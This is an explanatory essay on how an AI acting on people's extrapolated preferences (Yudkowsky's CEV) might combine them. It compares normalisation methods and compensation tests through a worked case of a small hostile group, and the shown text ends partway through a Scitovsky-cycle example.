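# Combining people's extrapolated preferences in an AI, and when compensation lets a small group prevail

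## What has to be combined, and the two ways it can go wrong

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what many people want into one decision for all of them. Elections are a familiar method. The formal study of such methods, social choice theory, began with the work of Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda on voting in eighteenth-century France, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Later economists and philosophers extended it from ballots to judgements about welfare.

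A newer version of the problem comes from proposals about what a very powerful AI should do. People often ask for things they would not want if they understood them better, so some writers propose an AI that acts on extrapolated preferences, meaning what a person would want if better informed, more reflective and closer to who they wish to be. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on the extrapolated preferences that humanity shares. Where those preferences differ, somebody has to decide how much one person's wish weighs against another's. That decision affects, among other things, how much a small group can extract from everyone else.

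### Fred, the diamond and the definition of CEV

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred said but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's "decision". He uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B, which is that he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

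The two Freds in that story differ by one missing fact. In a second story, they differ by more than that. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Someone who could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and came up with the justification afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. If his hatred shrank as he hopes, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

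This case involves more of what Yudkowsky calls "distance" than the diamond does. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation; at medium distance, he would need a long education first; at long distance, he would find his extrapolated wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also uses "spread" for how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" for how much a person's wishes contradict each other. He admits that all these measures are ad hoc.

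CEV applies the procedure to everybody, to work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had also grown up further in each other's company. The last condition is there because people change one another's minds, which a model of someone deciding alone would miss. The AI then acts where the resulting wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example. Nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would still want not to be turned into paperclips by a runaway machine, but they would probably not agree on the best pizza topping. So the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over pizza toppings.

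### Why people still disagree after extrapolation

Extrapolation would certainly remove some disagreement. Two people who argue about legalising euthanasia may differ only in what they think the law would lead to, and better knowledge would end the argument. Yudkowsky expects knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disputes of this sort. He also hopes for agreement because hatreds tend to cancel, since each side of a feud hates the other, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But when a reader asked how CEV forces people's volitions to cohere, he answered that it forces nothing, and that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent.

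The research organisation Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to expect that a lot of disagreement would survive reflection. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement reveals little about what people want them for. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that getting what you want matters would both favour curing diseases. But if each could design an ideal life, their designs would differ, and the first person's might be an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants. Social pressure also produces agreement that has little to do with reflection. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice.

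Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot are still close after 10 metres, whichever way each of them goes, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. On this view, people may broadly agree today only because nobody has reflected very far.

The image assumes that reflection has no strong pull towards one destination. An optimist would dispute this, and nobody has extrapolated a human being to find out, but a designer cannot rely on the optimist being right. Even Arbital's account allows that two people, Alice and Bob, might each expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. On that account, they can still agree on a procedure without agreeing on its result, much as two physicists with different estimates of the electron's mass can agree on an experiment. More recently, *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on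 AI and human flourishing, declines to assume that flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. If Alice and Bob agree on a procedure and their volitions then diverge, the outcome depends on how the procedure combines them.

### Utility functions, Pareto improvements and aggregation rules

That part is an aggregation rule, which takes the preferences of everyone in the group and returns a decision for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a function that assigns one result to every possible combination of votes. This definition is broad enough to include both majority rule and dictatorship, where the result is always whatever one particular person wants. For three people voting on two options, with ties allowed as results, the encyclopedia's formula gives 6,561 possible rules (three results for each of eight combinations of votes), so a designer needs reasons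 for preferring one.

The simplest input to a rule for combining preferences is each person's ranking of the options, but the majority's preferences can be circular even when every person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of the group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the rest rank z above x above y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

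Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting is not the only culprit. With three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet five conditions at once:

- it copes with any combination of rankings;
- it returns a complete and consistent ranking for the group;
- it puts x above y whenever everybody does;
- it ranks any two options by looking only at how people rank those two;
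- it makes nobody a dictator.

One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates above all with the economist Amartya Sen, is that rankings contain too little information. Someone who slightly prefers x to y and someone whom y would ruin both rank x above y.

A utility function puts this information back. It gives every outcome a number, and the gaps between the numbers represent how strongly one person prefers one outcome to another. If someone has tea at 0, coffee at 1 and cocoa at 3, the step from coffee to cocoa matters twice as much to that person as the step from tea to coffee. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying all of this person's numbers by ten would still represent the same preferences. A 6 in one person's function and a 1 in another's are therefore not yet comparable. Utility functions are also an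 idealisation. Yudkowsky remarks that human psychology does not run on them, so even a perfect extrapolation would lose something when converted into numbers.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Checking this requires no common scale across people, because a designer only compares how each person fares after the change with how that same person fared before it. But the test doesn't settle most real disputes, because a change fails if even one person loses anything.

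### Two ways for a rule to fail

A rule for combining preferences can let a few people impose their will on the rest, or let a majority treat the minority however it likes. Both worries appear in the literature on CEV.

The first problem comes from an attractive feature, the extra weight given to strong preferences. Yudkowsky did not want CEV to be a simple majority vote, and suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital applies this to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent machines, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. Weighing preferences by strength protects a minority with a great deal at stake, but it could also help a minority that strongly wants other people to suffer. A hostile preference is a preference for harm to others,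 held for its own sake and not as a bargaining move.

One version of CEV turned out to be very vulnerable to such people. The post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* calls it PCEV, for Parliamentarian CEV. In PCEV, delegates who represent billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection that he credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the delegates know that if talks fail, everyone will have an equal chance of becoming dictator, and suppose 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everybody else. The other 99% will concede almost anything to avoid the risk that one of the 1% becomes dictator. The 1%, he writes, "can steal the entire future". The objection concerns this particular assumption about what happens if talks fail, and he concludes that nobody should start from it.

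Yudkowsky described the opposite failure earlier, in 2004. He imagined that only 20% of people care about being good to others, even after extrapolation, and that the other 80% form a single bloc. The bloc might vote to disenfranchise the 20%. It might also let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, and the voters would lose nothing by allowing it. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

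He also refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because programmers who write in the rights have taken the decision away from humanity. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He instead proposed a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and may only approve it or stop it. He also would not start by granting each individual a separate wish. He argued that a collective procedure can vote to hand its power to individuals, but a system of separate individual wishes has no way to vote itself into anything else, so its founders' mistakes would be permanent.

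That argument has some force against writing rights in carelessly, but it does little to help the 20%. *Position* (2026), which proposes aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, makes the general point that CEV still judges what is correct by what humanity would want. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, the AI would deceive. Weighting preferences by strength does not reliably help either. Arbital describes a world in which 90% of people would gain so much from ruling over artificial slaves that their gains outweigh even the strong objections of everyone else.

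### The worked case

An invented case lets us test each rule for both failures with the same numbers. Of 100 people, 3 want the other 97 punished. The AI can bring about one of four outcomes. Under Nothing, it leaves things as they are. Under Shared benefit, it does something the 97 value and the 3 do not care about. Under Demand, it gives the 3 a limited version of the punishment they want. Under Severe harm, it gives them the full punishment.

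| Outcome | Utility for each of the 97 | Utility for each of the 3 | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared benefit | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| Demand | -0.5 | 6 | -30.5 |
| Severe harm | -100 | 10 | -9,670 |

The last column is based on the assumption that one unit means as much in one person's function as in anyone else's. Under that assumption, Shared benefit wins by a wide margin. Demand gives the 3 people a total of 18 and the 97 a total of -48.5, for an overall total of -30.5.

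The Pareto test narrows the options much less. It rules out only Nothing, because moving from Nothing to Shared benefit is a Pareto improvement in which 97 people gain and the other 3 lose nothing. The other three outcomes remain, including the worst. Any move away from Shared benefit hurts the 97, and any move away from Severe harm hurts the 3, who like it best. Any available move away from Demand that helps one group hurts the other.

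Rules can be compared by their smallest prevailing group, which is the fewest people who can get their demand adopted against everyone else. For the plain sum, we can find this number by varying how many people are hostile while keeping each person's utilities fixed. If Demand is chosen over Shared benefit, each hostile person gains 6 and each of the others loses 1.5. With 20 hostile people, the total gains and losses are both 120, so 21 are enough for Demand to win. A straight majority vote between the same two outcomes would take 51. Giving weight to strength of preference, which was supposed to protect the vegans, here more than halves the number of people a hostile group needs.

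If the groups are swapped, so that 97 people are hostile and 3 are their targets, Severe harm adds up to 670, Demand to 580.5 and Shared benefit to 3. Addition now selects Severe harm, the worst outcome for the 3 targets, although it protected the 97 targets when only 3 people were hostile.

Even the reassuring result in the original case depends on the assumption that different people's numbers are comparable as they stand. Multiplying the 3 hostile people's numbers by ten changes nothing about what they want or how they would choose, but Demand then totals 131.5 against 97 for Shared benefit. Later steps drop the comparability assumption.

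A designer who wants something better than the plain sum has several decisions to take, roughly in this order:

1. Whose preferences count. CEV starts from all people now alive, but one could argue for including animals or the dead, or for including only those who built the system.
2. How to put the preferences on one scale. This calls for a normalisation, a rule for rescaling people's utility functions so that they can be added.
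3. Which rule combines them. Besides adding, a designer could require a majority or unanimity (CEV itself asks for less agreement to block an action than to take one), let delegates bargain, or apply a compensation test, under which a change passes if the winners could pay the losers enough and still gain, whether or not they pay.
4. What happens if no agreement is reached. Bargainers measure every offer against this fallback, so it shapes the deal even when talks succeed.
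5. Which preferences to leave out. This comes last because the need for it depends on how much harm the earlier choices let through, and on whether extrapolation has already dissolved most hostility, as it did for Fred and Steve.

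## Deciding who counts and putting preferences on one scale

### All of humanity or a chosen few

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, everyone alive when the AI starts has a say. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay, argues for extrapolating only a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners. It argues that scanning 7 billion brains might cost too much and that some people would refuse. A fairly uniform group would also have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would find agreement more easily. The essay's weakest argument is that laureates are more likely than most people to turn out decent once extrapolated. One reader replied that laureates stand out mainly for intelligence, which extrapolation supplies anyway, and that great science has little to do with moral character.

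Yudkowsky had already objected that programmers who search for the wise and kind by their own criteria are "taking over the world by proxy", and that nobody would want al-Qaeda programmers to do it. The essay argues that one can simply judge Nobel laureates to be a better choice than al-Qaeda's candidates. That may well be true, but al-Qaeda's programmers would say the same of their own list, so the argument gives people who distrust the programmers no reason to accept the AI.

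Counting everyone also causes a problem if people can copy themselves. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) pointed out that software emulating a human brain would be easy to copy. In an early thought experiment about CEV, a villain exploits this by scanning his own brain and storing a trillion copies, each with a slightly different experience so that nobody can dismiss them as duplicates. If every copy counts as a person, the other 8 billion people have less than 1% of the total weight. The 3 hostile people in the worked case need far fewer copies. If they make 22 among them, the 25 hostile people together gain 150 from Demand while the 97 lose 145.5, so the plain sum now selects Demand.

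Each of the obvious fixes gives some group more influence. If the AI counts very similar minds as one, ordinary people who resemble each other lose influence and eccentrics gain it. If it weights minds by how much computing time they use, the rich can buy votes. If it consults every possible human mind, whoever defines "human" largely determines the result. Counting only people alive at an earlier cut-off date is more robust, because nobody can make copies in the past, but it still favours whichever groups had grown fastest by then and leaves out everyone born later.

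### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Once the list of people is fixed, the plain sum looks like the natural way to combine their preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with finally giving compelling arguments for it. The best-known argument, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, rests on three assumptions:

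- Each person chooses consistently between gambles, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made precise. Such a person acts as if maximising average utility. Someone with tea at 0, coffee at 1 and cocoa at 3 would be indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble with one chance in three of cocoa and two in three of tea.
- The group's preferences between gambles are consistent in the same way.
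- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group, and the group favours every Pareto improvement.

It follows that the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with every weight above zero.

By the third assumption, the group's verdict can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes lies halfway between them on every individual's scale, and by the second assumption it must also lie halfway on the group's scale. A rule that always preserves halfway points is linear, meaning it adds up the utilities with fixed weights.

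The theorem cannot fix the weights, because each person's unit is arbitrary and changing that person's weight can undo any rescaling. In the worked case, if each of the 97 has weight 1 and each of the 3 has weight w, Demand beats Shared benefit when 18w is more than 145.5, or w is above about 8.1. Severe harm beats Demand when w is above about 804. A designer can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions and still end up with Shared benefit, Demand or Severe harm. The theorem excludes only Nothing here, which the Pareto test had already excluded.

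The assumptions are also open to dispute. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that some of a person's values may not be measurable on a common scale. If they are right about the second point, assigning a single number to each outcome misdescribes even one person's values. The rest of this section takes the utility functions as given and covers how to choose the weights.

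### Does an impossibility theorem defeat CEV?

Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rankings, but the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that it would still hold if people supplied utility functions instead. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this true if the rule for combining them must also be continuous, meaning that a very slight change in one person's preferences never makes the group's preferences jump. They also proved that the conjecture is false without this requirement.

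*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) presented this as potentially one of the strongest objections to Yudkowsky's proposal. It argued that the theorem applies to an AI that models people as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, because their theory includes a continuity axiom. This seems to confuse their axiom, which is about how one person ranks gambles, with the theorem's condition, which is about the rule for combining people's preferences.

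Commenters under the post located the difficulty better. One of them, Nisan, explained that the theorem applies when each utility function is known only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. The designer must then pick a normalisation, and any continuous one will give a different answer when somebody removes outcomes from the list. Another commenter, Qiaochu Yuan, said that adding the normalised utilities violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a version of Arrow's condition that a third option must not affect the ranking of two others. He also doubted that Schmeidler and Kalai had chosen the right definition of a small change in preferences. If people's utilities were already comparable, the theorem would not apply, but the sum could then be dominated by a "utility monster", someone whose preferences are strong enough to outweigh everybody else's. The writer Gwern added that people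 would have a large incentive to become one.

Yudkowsky asked what goes wrong if one just adds up preferences, and why he should care. He did not think independence was morally required. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend, and thought it might be fair to make people pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about. Removing an outcome that was never going to win can then change what people must pay to block the others.

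That is a fair answer to the theorem, which rules out a perfect method and leaves many tolerable ones. But in the auction, people who must spend nearly their whole budget on preventing one catastrophe have little left for anything else.

### Range and variance normalisation

Range normalisation makes the distance between a person's best and worst outcomes the same for everybody. It divides each utility by that distance:

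normalised u(x) = u(x) / (max u − min u).

Variance normalisation instead equalises how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. With N outcomes and a mean utility of m,

normalised u(x) = u(x) / σ, where σ = √[ Σ(u(x) − m)² / N ].

Both formulas solve the problem of arbitrary units. Multiplying the hostile people's utilities by ten also multiplies their range and their σ by ten, so it no longer affects the decision. Neither formula sets a common zero, because adding a constant to someone's utilities never changes which outcome has the highest total.

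In the worked case, each of the 97 has a range of 101, from -100 for Severe harm to 1 for Shared benefit, and each of the 3 hostile people has a range of 10. If the AI chooses Demand over Shared benefit, each of the 3 gains 6/10 and each of the 97 loses 1.5/101 after dividing by these ranges. The 3 gain 1.80 in total and the 97 lose 1.44, so Demand wins. Variance normalisation gives the same result. The standard deviation is 43.4 for each of the 97 and 4.24 for each of the 3, so the total gain is 4.24 and the total loss is 3.35.

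If Severe harm is removed from the list, the range of each of the 97 shrinks from 101 to 1.5. Each of them then loses a full unit if Shared benefit is not chosen, so Shared benefit wins easily under range normalisation, by 97 to 3. It also wins under variance normalisation. Nobody's feelings about Shared benefit or Demand have changed. When Severe harm is on the list, the gap between it and the other options takes up nearly all of the scale for each of the 97, which reduces the weight of everything else they want.

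*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper that argues for variance normalisation, considers several alternatives. Mean difference normalisation equalises the average gap between two outcomes. MADAM, short for mean absolute deviation around the median, equalises the average distance from a person's middle outcome. Max-mean normalisation equalises the distance from the average outcome to the best. Each method sets the weight w that Harsanyi's theorem left open. In the worked case, some of the resulting weights are above the threshold of 8.1 and others are below it.

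| Normalisation | Weight of each of the 3 (each of the 97 has 1) | Winner | Smallest group that gets Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Shared benefit | 21 |
| Range | 10.1 | Demand | 3 |
| Variance | 10.2 | Demand | 3 |
| Mean difference | 8.4 | Demand | 3 |
| MADAM | 6.3 | Shared benefit | 4 |
| Max-mean | 4.3 | Shared benefit | 6 |

These figures come from normalising over the four outcomes on offer, which the paper calls a narrow method. It argues for broad methods, which set each person's scale once, across all the choices that might ever come up. One of its reasons is that when only two outcomes are available, every narrow method gives each person one full unit for the preferred outcome. The decision then becomes a majority vote, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A broad method would also keep the AI's choice from changing when Severe harm is no longer available.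 But it would do so by keeping the 97 people's scale stretched even when nobody could bring about Severe harm.

### Equal say, and the person who wants only one thing

The case for variance rests on what the paper calls the principle of equal say. Someone who rates all outcomes the same does not affect which outcome has the highest total, and a person's influence grows as their utility function moves away from being flat. If each function is a point in space, with one coordinate per outcome, its straight-line distance from the nearest flat function is proportional to σ. Equal variance therefore puts everyone equally far from having no say. Other ways of measuring distance lead to range normalisation or MADAM. A second argument is based on how much a little extra weight for one person would improve the decision by that person's own standards, before anything is known about what the others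 want. Making this improvement equal for everyone also leads to variance.

Most of the paper is about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and it only tentatively favours variance. Its arguments also average over every way the others' preferences might turn out, so they guarantee nothing about a particular population where 97 people share the same fear.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg applies the proposal to billions of people and one powerful AI. He imagines a person, Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all others. Ordinary people would be nearly as happy with countless small variations on their favourite future, and would find countless futures nearly as bad as their worst one. Cederborg concludes that Bob would outvote billions of them, even if they all regarded his option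 as the worst possible.

Suppose there are N options, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. His utilities have a mean of 1/N and a variance of (N − 1)/N². After normalisation, the gap between his favourite and any other option is N/√(N − 1), or about √N when N is large. An ordinary person who rates half the options 1 and the other half 0 has a variance of 1/4, so their normalised gap is 2. Bob therefore outvotes about √N/2 ordinary people. With a million options he outvotes 500 people, and with about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options he outvotes 8 billion.

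The number of possible futures is far greater than that. One of Cederborg's examples is a family of successor AIs in which every person's delegate gets between 0 and 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates produces about 10⁴⁰ designs. The other methods that Cederborg criticises do even worse than variance normalisation. By the same calculation, Bob outvotes about N/4 people under mean difference normalisation and N/2 under MADAM.

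The half-and-half assumption matters little. If ordinary people rated only 1% of the options highly, their gap would be about 10 instead of 2, and Bob would need 25 times as many options for the same power. How the AI counts options matters much more, because Cederborg's conclusion requires Bob's favourite to be a minute fraction of the total. Cederborg holds that the conclusion follows however one counts them, but his reason covers only ordinary people, who have many near-best and near-worst options on any count. If an option counts for a share p of the total, a person who wants only that option outvotes about 1/(2√p) others. If an AI sorted all possible futures into 1,000 equally weighted kinds, Bob could outvote only about 16 people.

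However, sorting can prevent the AI from representing what some people want. Bob cares about differences that everyone else finds trivial, so his favourite future would share a category with futures he considers worthless. Most people would probably accept that, but the designer would be deciding which preferences count by deciding which differences between futures count. A person with an unusual but harmless wish would lose influence in the same way.

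Having more than one Bob also provides some safety. If two people each want a different single option, their gaps are equally large, so neither can outvote the other, and the rest of humanity decides between the two. That is better than obeying either person unconditionally, but it is still a poor choice if both options are awful.

Cederborg argues that the problem hardly arises with moral theories, for which the method was mainly designed. A person weighing theories considers a handful of actions, and it would be surprising if one theory called for hurting another. But among billions of people, some will want to hurt others.

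### Armstrong's case for range normalisation

Range normalisation gives Bob no special power, because the gap between his best and worst options is one unit, the same as everybody else's, however many options there are. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, who worked on normalisation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, calls this method the "dumbest" but finds that it has the best formal properties.

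One of these is indifference to clones. If everyone rates two options identically, deleting one leaves each person's highest and lowest ratings unchanged, so range normalisation is unaffected. All the other methods Armstrong compares can be affected, and in the worked case this can alter the decision. Under mean difference normalisation, Demand wins with the original four outcomes. Adding a second version of Nothing, identical except that the AI prints its report in blue ink, lowers the weight of each hostile person from 8.4 to 7.8, and Shared benefit wins instead.

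Armstrong has a related worry about irrelevant facts that an AI could observe before it acts, such as whether a distant star's light is slightly redder than expected. If the AI may respond differently to each colour, it has many more policies to choose from, even though nobody cares about the star. Distinguishing the colours changes the scales under variance and mean difference normalisation, but not under range and max-mean normalisation, so a designer who uses either of the first two methods cannot safely ignore irrelevant details. Anyone who could add options to the list could also manipulate the result.

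Range normalisation ignores how much people have at stake. If someone cared only about pizza toppings, the difference between the best and worst topping would count as much for them as the difference between Shared benefit and Severe harm counts for one of the 97. A similar objection appears in the paper that favours variance normalisation. Someone who sorts all options into acceptable and forbidden has a full unit at stake in almost every decision, while someone with one extreme hope and one extreme fear has hardly anything at stake in most of them.

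Armstrong is uneasy about the role of the worst outcome, which he suspects "opens the utility up to extortion". The worked case supports this suspicion, since the worse the punishment people fear, the fewer hostile people it takes to overrule them on lesser matters. If each of the 97 rated Severe harm at -250 instead of -100, their range would be 251, and even 1 hostile person could impose Demand on 99 others. The hostile person would gain 0.60 and the 99 would lose 0.59 between them.

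Armstrong finds max-mean the most appealing method. It measures how far the best policy improves on a random one. In the worked case it selects Shared benefit, and it gives Bob less weight than an ordinary person. But as the paper on variance points out, it gives more weight to someone who dreads a single outcome than to someone who longs for a single outcome. That helps the 97 here, who have one outcome to dread, but the protection is weak. If each of the 3 rated Demand at 10, as highly as Severe harm, they would gain 6 in total from Demand while the 97 would lose 5.62, so Demand would win.

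According to Armstrong, all these methods can also reward dishonesty, because a person sometimes gets a better outcome if the AI uses a false utility function for them. An AI that extrapolates preferences might detect the lie, since it would examine the person's mind rather than rely on what they say. It would not detect a lie in people who had really changed their preferences to make them count for more.

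A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed scaling preferences so that a dollar is worth the same to everybody, instead of letting extreme and unlikely outcomes set the scale. The commenter conceded that this could also give strange results for anyone who doesn't care about dollars.

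## The compensation test and its contradictions

In the 1930s, some economists looked for a way to judge policies without normalising anyone's preferences. They compared what people would give up or accept in goods or money, which avoided measuring one person's utility against another's. They were thinking of tariffs and taxes, so applying their method to an AI goes beyond what they proposed.

### Why economists turned to compensation

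Earlier economists had compared people's gains directly. Arthur Pigou and others argued that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so taxing the rich to give to the poor raises total welfare. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Lionel Robbins objected that this argument compares different people's utility, which involves ethical judgements.

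The objection also threatened much less controversial advice. Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain could be said to exceed the landowners' losses only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense. Robbins thought nobody was entitled to assume that they did.

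Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could replace them all with a thermometer of his own, but Hicks thought that was a job for prophets and social reformers. The economist could instead average the readings, but Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, even equal weights. Harsanyi's later theorem also leaves the weights undetermined. Hicks preferred a third method, which he credited to Nicholas Kaldor.

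The compensation test arose from doubt that we can compare different people's utilities. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that we can. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, takes a middle position. If Zara is healthy and safe while Juan is dying of a haemorrhagic fever, we can surely say that Zara is better off, even if we could not rank two people in similar circumstances. By that reasoning, a designer doesn't need a compensation test to see that Severe harm in the worked case is a bad bargain. The test would be more useful in closer cases.

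### Kaldor's test and Hicks's test

Kaldor's test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, not that they pay. Kaldor calls it a political question whether the landlords, the losers in his example, should actually receive anything. *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making* (Lozada, 2024) quotes the passage at length.

Suppose Adam has 6 apples and Eve has 4 bananas. Adam always values an apple as much as two bananas, while Eve always values a banana as much as two apples. An irrigation scheme would leave Adam with 2 fewer apples and Eve with 6 more bananas. The scheme passes Kaldor's test because Eve could give Adam 4 bananas, which would exactly make up for his loss, and still be 2 bananas ahead.

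Hicks used the same test in 1939. The version now named after him starts from the situation without the change, and a change passes if the losers could not profitably pay the winners to give it up. Here Eve would want 12 apples to give up 6 bananas, but Adam would pay at most the 2 apples he stands to lose, so the scheme passes Hicks's test too.

Economists often restate both tests in terms of willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a change, and willingness to accept, the least they would take to put up with it. Kaldor's test compares what the winners would pay with what the losers would accept. Hicks's test compares what the winners would accept to go without the change with what the losers would pay to prevent it. Lozada prefers to speak of "willingness and ability to pay", because nobody can offer more than they own. Poor people who live next to a polluting factory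 may offer little for clean air, which reflects their wealth more than how much they mind the pollution.

In the irrigation example, Adam and Eve each judged their own bundles of fruit. The method was attractive because it did not require putting their preferences on a common scale.

### Scitovsky's reversal

Two years later, Tibor Scitovsky found that making a change and reversing it can both pass Kaldor's test. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains his result, which can occur only if the change produces more of one good and less of another.

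Suppose Adam and Eve have the same tastes as before and must choose between two plans. Orchard yields 10 apples and 5 bananas, of which Adam gets 2 apples and Eve gets the rest. Plantation yields 5 apples and 10 bananas, of which Eve gets 2 bananas and Adam gets the rest.

If they move from Orchard to Plantation, Adam wins and Eve loses. But Adam could give Eve 7 bananas. She would then have 9, which she likes exactly as much as the 8 apples and 5 bananas she had under Orchard. Adam would keep 5 apples and a banana, which is better than his original 2 apples, so the move passes the compensation test.

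Now suppose they move back. Eve gains and Adam loses, but she could give him 7 of her apples. He would then have 9 apples, which he likes exactly as much as the 5 apples and 8 bananas he had under Plantation. Eve would keep an apple and 5 bananas, which she prefers to 2 bananas. So the move back also passes Kaldor's test, and an AI that followed the test would switch between the two plans forever.

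The reversal happens because each plan gives most of its main crop to the person who values it less. Under Orchard, Eve holds most of the apples but would rather have bananas, so Plantation's harvest looks like an improvement. Under Plantation, Adam holds most of the bananas but would rather have apples, so Orchard's harvest looks better. The value of a harvest depends on who owns it, and the two plans divide ownership differently.

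Hicks's test contradicts itself in the opposite way. A change passes it only when the reverse change fails Kaldor's test. So neither move between Orchard and Plantation passes, and whichever plan is already in place would stay.

Measuring gains and losses in money makes the problem worse. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that it can arise even when the total of every good stays the same. In his example, two people move from one efficient distribution to another, and prices change. The winner would pay more than the loser would need, and the same is true when they move back. Each comparison uses prices that would change if the winner actually paid the loser. According to the New Palgrave entry, later work found that such reversals are the rule whenever relative prices change and people can substitute one good for another.

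These contradictions disappear if there is only one good. A designer might therefore try to measure everything in a single resource, much like the commenter who suggested making a dollar worth the same to everybody. But the choice of resource can decide the outcome. Suppose a change gives Adam something he values at 3 apples and takes from Eve something she values at 4 apples. The change is a net loss of 1 apple. But if Adam values his gain at 6 bananas and Eve values her loss at 2, the same change is a net gain of 4 bananas. Lozada cites a 1997 paper by Kjell Arne Brekke for the point that a person counts for more when the resource used for measurement is something they value little. If that resource is money, the rich usually count for more, and Pivato notes that a wealthy minority could buy the policy it wants.

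### Cycles when both tests are required

Scitovsky's remedy was to require both tests. A change would pass only if the winners could compensate the losers afterwards and if no redistribution beforehand could have made everybody better off than the change would. This blocks the switch between Orchard and Plantation in both directions. Longer cycles are still possible, as an example with two smaller harvests shows.

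| Plan | Adam gets | Eve gets |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 2 apples | 8 apples, 5 bananas |
| Small Plantation | 1 apple | 3 apples, 9 bananas |
| Plantation | 5 apples, 8 bananas | 2 bananas |
| Small Orchard | 9 apples, 3 bananas | 1 banana |

In a move from Orchard to Small Plantation, Eve loses 5 apples and gains 4 bananas, which leaves her better off by the equivalent of 3 apples. Adam loses 1 apple. The move passes both tests because Eve could compensate Adam and still gain, and Adam could not offer her enough to stay with Orchard.

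The next move is to Plantation, which yields one more apple and one more banana but gives nearly all of the fruit to Adam. He could give Eve an apple and 8 bananas, leaving her as well off as before, and keep 4 apples instead of 1. Eve could not have compensated him for forgoing the move, because even the whole harvest of Small Plantation is worth only 17 bananas to him, and his share of Plantation is worth 18. This move also passes both tests.

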